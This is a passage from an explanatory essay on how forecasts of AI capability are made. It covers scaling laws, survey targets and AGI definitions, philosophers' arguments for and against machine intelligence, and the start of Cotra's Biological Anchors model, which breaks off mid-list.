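# The near future of artificial intelligence: how capability forecasts are made, what they assume and how they have fared

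## What a forecast of AI capability consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what these systems will be able to do in the future. People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and governments and investors now plan around them. The forecasts vary widely in quality. Some include a model and a range of dates, while others confidently name a year with little support.

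In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) made a forecast that is old enough to check. Floridi complained that forecasters prefer predictions that are uncontroversial or untestable, such as catastrophes too distant for the forecasters to live to see. He was willing to risk being wrong, and based his forecast on the data that AI learns from and the problems that people give it. His analysis of the data led him to predict that developers would rely less on records of the past and more on data that machines generate. He also predicted, from the problems, that people would go on reshaping their surroundings to suit machines. For example, he expected box-like appliances that iron clothes, and doubted that homes would fill with androids that iron the way people do.

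Floridi's account contains most of the parts of a forecast. Its target, the thing it predicts, is which tasks AI will do well. Its inputs, the factors that drive the outcome, are the kind of data and the nature of the problem. It also has rules that lead from the inputs to performance. The clearest is that if people can turn a process into a game whose rules fix every legal move in advance, as in chess, then AI can produce its own training data and become the best player in the world.

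Floridi gave no dates or probabilities. A reader in 2026 can tell whether developers moved toward machine-made data, but not whether they did so earlier or later than Floridi expected, or how likely Floridi thought the move was. Computing power also plays almost no part in the essay, except as a measure of how complex a problem is. Many later forecasters made it their main input, so following their reasoning requires knowing roughly how training works.

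### How developers train a language model

Most recent forecasts are about language models, which are programs that produce text. A language model contains a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first split text into tokens, the units the model processes, which are each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

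The loss measures the model's error in this process. It is high when the model gave the right token a low probability and falls as that probability rises. (Precisely, it is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.) In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser interviews the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argues that predicting the next word is a special skill because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

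Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Floridi's example was AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A developer might give a language model a mathematics problem or a programming task and let it write many attempts. A program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code, and the training program raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that passed. Where no program can check the answer, the score may come from human raters or from another model trained to imitate their preferences. Such scores are slower to collect and easier to get wrong.

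### From compute to error

Forecasters use the word compute for the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. They count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how much a training run needs. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments costs about twice that, so four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, total compute C is therefore approximately

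C = 6ND

The approximation leaves out a smaller cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut it by about 5%. A formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data is a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind:

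L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training. The researchers fitted the five constants E, A, B, a and b to the losses they had observed.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected those constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the corrected constants give a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. The table shows the effect of making both the model and its training text ten times larger, and then ten times larger again.

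| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute in FLOP (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the row above it. The part of the loss that training can remove, everything above E, falls from 0.71 to 0.31 and then to 0.14. The probability given to the right token rises from about 8% to 12% and then to 14%, against a ceiling of 16%. Returns diminish at a predictable rate, and this regularity is the main reason forecasters trust compute as an input.

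A developer can also use a scaling law to decide how to split a computing budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues got this split wrong. For a tenfold larger budget, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to training settings that Kaplan's team had not adjusted for the length of each run, and recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

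The constants published for Chinchilla's scaling law were also faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the curve again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, so its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 that Chinchilla used. Such errors grow as the curve is extrapolated to more compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute C as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), where a and b are the fitted exponents for parameters and tokens. If compute grows ten-thousandfold, the corrected exponents lower the ratio by about a fifth, while the original exponents more than double it.

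The formula has other weaknesses. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the larger run being predicted. The last row of the table is already such an extrapolation, since the largest models in the original experiments had little more than 16 billion parameters. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a replacement formula for cases where data is scarce and developers reuse it, and this formula extrapolated better in 16 of 18 comparisons. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only if training cost is the only concern. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train some small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run.

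A bigger difficulty is that forecasters want to predict abilities, such as drafting a contract or finding a bug, and the formula predicts only loss. It also covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. Forecasters try to relate loss to abilities using benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had, on average, expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Hoffmann and colleagues published their paper. Lower loss did go with higher scores, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gain from the scaling law.

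### What the forecaster is predicting

Forecasts of very advanced AI use several targets, and people often quote the dates as though the targets were interchangeable. Surveys of AI researchers mostly use high-level machine intelligence, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept this definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The definition concerns feasibility, so it could be met before any company had replaced an employee. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labor, the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

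The researchers in the survey, taken together, gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor only by 2116. The two targets are nearly the same by definition, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents to the labor question first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may have pictured adoption even though the question asked about feasibility. Only the question on high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A writer who substitutes one target for the other changes the forecast by nearly 70 years.

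Forecasts can use similar terms for different levels of capability. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) concerned "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials as "high-level machine intelligence" but a lower threshold. It requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the loosest target of all. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Roughly, it means AI that does most intellectual work as well as people. The precise versions measure different things:

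- OpenAI, in its Charter, defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's thinking, and scores it on ten equally weighted abilities adapted from human intelligence tests.
- Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to place a system among a representative sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. A system below the human median on even one of them has a significant weakness.
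- The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so a high score on familiar work counts for little.

The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies families of definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Under the economic definitions the answer was indeterminate, because evidence that AI had replaced labor was lacking. One person did the sorting and scoring, and someone else might classify things differently, but such disagreement is easy to find outside the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of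 AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" that doesn't define AGI can't be properly checked, and the same is true of a forecast with no date.

### Dates and probabilities

Forecasters are usually unsure of the year and can express this with a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates. The median is the date the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. It may not be the most likely year, and it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but the forecast also gave a 10% chance of it by 2027. Reporting only the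 median would omit that earlier chance, which matters most to anyone planning for an early arrival.

The distribution a survey reports also depends partly on how the researchers process the answers. Each respondent gave Grace and colleagues three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average can describe a view that nobody holds. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2036 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, and 2036 becomes the group's median.

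The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues could not tell which was more accurate and gave them equal weight.

### Two traditions of forecasting

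Forecasters have arrived at their dates in two main ways. Some start from a view of what thinking is. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems by manipulating symbols, and they believed that people also think by manipulating symbols. Others extend a measured trend. In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. He extended the long fall in the price of calculation, and expected a supercomputer that powerful by 2010 and a personal computer that powerful by 2030.

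Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and the machines he predicted were still not close. The hardware trend Moravec relied on held, and supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second by 2002, earlier than he forecast. But his rule for inferring ability from hardware failed, because no machine with human abilities arrived with the hardware. Floridi's method is closer to Simon's, though his temperament is not. His essay starts from the view that AI gets tasks done without intelligence, and infers from that where AI should work.

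### What AI systems can do in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They top the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale.

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model found the proof, and the public model GPT-6 Astra then rewrote it in a form that a computer could check. According to figures collected by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz,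 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

A model's abilities are uneven. On its release, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Results also depend on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

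AI systems are less reliable than their headline scores suggest. A common measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes for 80%. The article also describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

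In the most direct check, Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with those two newer models and four others, and found that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

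## Philosophers' arguments about what machines can and cannot do

Some philosophers argue that machines will never match a competent human employee, and others argue that they eventually will. Most of their arguments concern what is possible, but forecasters also have to estimate when it will happen.

To get from "a machine could do this" to "a machine will do this soon", a forecaster needs four premises:

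- Possibility: no law of physics or mathematics rules out a machine that does the task.
- Discovery: people can find a way to build it.
- Effort: they will have the resources and the desire to build it.
- Rate: at their present speed, the remaining work will take years and not centuries.

Philosophers can say a good deal about what is possible for machines and something about discovery, but the rate of progress has to be measured. Masley, in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, argues that everything the brain does is a physical process, so the brain is itself a machine, and a machine that does everything the brain does is possible. Masley adds that building one might take thousands of years or might happen tomorrow.

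### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

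The storage figure came from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of that capacity. The harder problem was writing the program. Turing could produce about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits. This calculation contains a rate, but Turing started with the fifty years and worked out the number of people from it. He gave no reason in the paper why the job should take fifty years rather than twenty or two hundred, and he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

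No program met the standard by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, though many people objected that the persona excused its mistakes. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games with a person and a machine, as Turing had described. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

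Turing's prediction was therefore about 25 years too early, and his estimates of the computing resources needed were much further off. At 16 binary digits per parameter, Llama 3.1 occupies about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. Turing also thought that computers probably did not need to be faster. Llama uses two operations per parameter to produce one token, which would take about 25 years on a computer doing a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of machines in 1950.

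Turing's prediction of the method was more accurate. He wanted a quicker approach than using sixty programmers, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. This is a fair description of how developers train language models now.

### Chalmers's arguments from brains and evolution

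The philosopher David Chalmers set out two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines AI for this purpose as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
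3. An emulated brain would be AI.
4. So, unless something stops people from using this ability, there will be AI before long.

Disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention might stop them. The date depends entirely on the second premise, and Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the premise by pointing out that computers can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that biologists keep learning more about the brain. Neither point shows how fast progress will be, and the available evidence on speed is discouraging. A reader's review in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm (a human brain has about 86 billion) and still could not model its behaviour.

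According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Even if it didn't, "much faster" could still mean centuries. The first nervous systems appeared more than 500 million years ago, so a process a million times faster than evolution would still take more than 500 years.

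Chalmers did give dates, but based them on the history of AI rather than on these arguments. Progress had repeatedly disappointed the field's pioneers, and Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Chalmers would therefore have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Chalmers also doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the program directly, and listed machine learning among the alternatives, a judgement that has held up well.

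### Understanding and performance

Some people who say that machines cannot think do not expect them to fail at any task. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to match the shapes in each question to other shapes, copies those out, and passes back answers that seem sensible to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer running a program also handles symbols only by their shape. Since the person in the room does not understand Chinese, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

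Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the person inside doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Whoever is right, Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, so his thought experiment gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a task. Chalmers therefore sets it aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A system that produced superintelligent answers would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

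Floridi separates the two questions in a similar way. A dishwasher may clean dishes better than a person, but it cleans them differently and needs no intelligence to do it. Floridi treats AI as "a reservoir of smart agency on tap", where agency means the ability to act on a task and get a result. Someone who accepts this can expect AI to do many jobs and still deny that it thinks.

Capability tests cannot settle whether a machine understands. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) connects Searle's argument with the problem of other minds, the difficulty of knowing whether any other being has inner experience. Testing a sceptic's claim against the record requires a task at which the sceptic expects machines to fail.

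### Dreyfus on common sense and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus named many such tasks. In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote down facts and rules for a program to apply, an approach known as symbolic AI. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that their optimism rested on four assumptions:

- Biological: the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches.
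- Psychological: the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- Epistemological: people can express everything they know in terms of logical relations.
- Ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus thought neuroscience was already against the biological assumption, since neurons seemed to carry information in the rate of their pulses, which varies continuously. The psychological assumption lacked evidence. The other two led to a problem about relevance:

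1. A program has only the facts and rules that someone has stated for it.
2. Which of those facts matter depends on the situation.
3. To recognise the situation, the program must pick out its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some wider situation. This leads to a regress.
4. People avoid the regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some things matter to them. A programmer would have to write all of that down, and in some situation or other any fact might turn out to be important.

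Dreyfus concluded that rule-based programs would fail wherever a task required common sense, and he doubted that their early successes were first steps toward anything. Researchers were struggling with a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how a program can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces the problem to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch its battery from a room containing a bomb. The first version pulls out the wagon that holds both the battery and the bomb. An improved version checks so many irrelevant consequences of moving the wagon that the bomb goes off before it acts.

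Twenty years later, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) applied the argument to Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down the knowledge that people take for granted. One of Lenat's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if Mary had smashed it, they would take it to mean the window. Dreyfus suspected that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place rather than look up facts about dogs and windows. He argued that adding facts might even make the program worse, because it would have more to search. Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success. Dreyfus expected the symbolic approach to be over by the end of the century, and he was largely right.

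Dreyfus's early critics still had a fair point. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, on the Daily Papert site, the AI researcher Seymour Papert complained that Dreyfus treated a failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950. He agreed that no list of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, but he distinguished these rules of conduct from the natural laws that govern a person's body, which he called laws of behaviour. A person may follow such laws even if nobody can state them. To illustrate this, Turing described a short program he had written that answered one number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its further answers from earlier ones.

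### Whether learned networks refuted Dreyfus

The 1972 book sorts intelligent activity into four areas, with a verdict on each.

| Area | Examples Dreyfus gave | Verdict in 1972 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation with a dictionary | Programmable | Routine |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; theorems with a mechanical proof procedure | Programmable | Routine |
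| Complex formal | Chess and go; theorems with no mechanical procedure | Partly programmable | Machines beat the best players and prove open theorems |
| Nonformal | Riddles; translation that depends on context; distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Learned networks do all three; hand-written rules never did them well |

The last verdict was right about programs made of explicit facts and rules but wrong about computers in general, and the text mostly supports the narrower reading. Dreyfus wrote that such techniques could not *directly* reproduce adult behaviour, and left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn. He also pointed out that a simulated network of neurons would not be a rule-based program in the relevant sense, even though it ran on a digital computer. He thought a chess program would need something like a master's sense of which areas of the board are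 promising or threatening. AlphaZero has a rough equivalent, a network that estimates the chance of winning from a position and which moves are worth considering.

Language models handle relevance in a similar way. Most are transformers, a kind of network that turns each token into several lists of numbers. One list, the query, represents the kind of information relevant to the token, and another, the key, represents the kind of information the token can supply to others. The model multiplies the current token's query by an earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The higher this sum (the dot product), the more the earlier token influences the current one. The model repeats this process over many layers. In the sentence about Mary, a trained model can give "dog" a strong influence on "it" when she wants it, and "window" when she smashes it. The model learns in training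 how to compute these numbers, so no programmer writes a rule for this, and the model doesn't need to classify the situation first.

By 1992 neural networks had returned to favour. Dreyfus granted that they avoided his attack on rules, but thought they were "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail". He now objected that a network has to generalise from its training examples to new cases, and can do so in countless ways that fit the examples. He told the story, possibly apocryphal, of an army network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. To generalise as people do, he argued, a machine would have to share enough of their concerns and structure, and building such a machine seemed about as unlikely as writing down all of common sense. He added that a procedure that kept statistics on every combination of features would have to keep an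 impossible number, and that the brain's hundreds of trillions of connections held more than any foreseeable computer could.

This second argument has fared worse than the first. Networks use the same parameters for all combinations of features rather than keeping a separate statistic for each. A model with a trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number of connections in the brain, still handles sentences like Lenat's. Dreyfus had also discussed Madeleine, a blind woman without the use of her hands who acquired common sense from books that people read to her. He argued that she still had a body, feelings and social skills, which might be necessary for learning even from books. Language models have no body and learned largely from text, but they have acquired enough common sense to hold a conversation, follow a story and write working software, so those abilities do not require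 a body.

One of his doubts about reinforcement learning has held up better. In a game the rules determine the score, but he saw no simple rule for scoring how well a person copes with everyday life. Developers still have this problem, as they make the fastest progress on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Later writers in Dreyfus's tradition have raised different objections. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that transformers avoid the problems of explicit rules, but objects that they calculate relevance with dot products and do not care about anything. By itself, this is a claim about understanding that no benchmark could refute. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods fluently, as a structural result of having language without a world to live in. Developers can test this claim, because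 it implies that scaling up the same design should not remove the problem.

Perhaps the best defence of Dreyfus is that the models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the training text. Those people had bodies and needs, and what mattered to them shaped what they wrote. This would explain why a machine without concerns of its own generalises in a fairly human way. It would also mean that a machine can get a human sense of relevance second-hand, which Dreyfus did not expect. The remaining failures should then be in skills that people rarely put into words.

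### Boden's forecast

In 2017 the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote for Project Syndicate that AGI was "certainly not in our foreseeable future". She allowed that someone might achieve it one day, and her only reason for the forecast was that it is too difficult. In the article she didn't identify a mechanism that would block AGI or estimate how much work remained, so her forecast has the same gap as the optimists' arguments. "Foreseeable" also has no fixed length. The forecast has held for nine years if AGI means meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but it has already failed under a looser definition, such as the one OpenAI's president seemed to have in mind in September 2026.

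Boden predicted more specifically that AI companions for elderly people would never "be able to match an appropriate human response" in an emotional conversation about someone's memories. This is partly a claim about performance, and early evidence is against it. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare a chatbot's answers to 195 patient questions with answers that doctors had posted on an online forum. The professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. Doctors may be less kind than usual when answering strangers for free, and writing a single answer is much easier than keeping someone company for years. Boden's other objection, that a machine's sympathy is "literally meaningless", is about understanding, which these ratings don't measure.

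### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most sweeping denial comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, maintain that AGI is mathematically impossible. The review in Astral Codex Ten condenses the argument to four steps:

1. Building AGI requires software that emulates the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
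2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Mathematics cannot describe complex systems well enough for a computer to emulate them.
4. So computers cannot have general intelligence.

When the first edition came out, Smith said that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). The book's forecast of "never" has no end date, so a success at any time would disprove it, while continued failure would not confirm it.

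Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the money of a single gambler who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with a dollar, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about $131, while the typical gambler has half a cent.

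AI developers fit a model to a sample of past data. A low error on that sample indicates a low error later only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations that no past sample represents. Dreyfus had made a similar point using the oil crisis of 1973, when even the people training a network might no longer have known the right answers.

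Landgrebe and Smith are right that training offers no guarantee in a changing world. But a machine without a guarantee may still succeed, and people also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation, and as strict materialists they accept that at least one physical system can do this. They argue that nobody could obtain the model needed to copy that system, since simulating a brain exactly would require the starting state of about 10^26 particles. This is a serious objection to the most literal form of emulation, but it matters much less to developers who train a network on tasks without trying to copy a brain, just as evolution produced brains without equations for them.

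The first step of the argument therefore seems the weakest. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. Meteorologists can't model the atmosphere completely, but their forecasts are useful and have improved for decades. How much human work a partial model of the mind can do is an empirical question.

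Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that models are becoming more general. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which the top systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but tests that reject correct answers lower it. On a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, leading models scored only about 23% at its release in 2025, though OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 that December. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible.

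Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction, that on fresh problems kept out of training, machines will fail at any sequence of tokens that the training data did not contain. Taken literally, this is false, since almost any long conversation contains sequences that nobody has written before. A more charitable reading is that models will fail at unfamiliar *kinds* of problem. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers found that models from early 2025 failed completely at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles passed a certain size. By late 2026 an OpenAI model had found a proof for Navier–Stokes that no training text contained, and GPT-6 Astra had solved most of the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3.

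Mathematics and puzzles have definite answers, though, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about open-ended surroundings, where the evidence fits it better. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco lost money through mistakes that an ordinary manager would probably have avoided. Landgrebe and Smith predict this kind of failure, but it is also to be expected from a technology that is still improving, and they do not specify the level of performance at which the improvement should stop.

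## Computing power and better algorithms

One old way to forecast when machines will match people takes the human brain as the measure of how much computing power is enough. The forecaster estimates how much calculation a brain does, then works out the year when developers will be able to afford that much. This assumes that people will by then have found adequate ways to use the computing power.

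Moravec got his figure of ten trillion operations a second by estimating how much calculation a computer would need to do the retina's job, then scaling that up to the size of the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure about 2,000 times higher, and expected machines to reach human level by 2029. Both men counted only the calculation needed to run a brain, but training a modern network takes far more calculation than running it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and needs about 3.5 × 10^11 to produce a token.

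### Cotra's Biological Anchors model

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, a 169-page study usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra (2020), a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when some developer would be able to afford to train a single model with that effect.

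The main version of the calculation starts from the speed of the brain:

1. The brain has roughly 10^15 connections. Each carries about one signal a second, and each signal is worth about one FLOP, so the brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra took this from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose range ran from 10^13 to 10^17.
2. Engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones, so Cotra allowed the machine ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP a second.
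3. A network that does this much calculation would, by the proportions of 2020, have several hundred trillion parameters.
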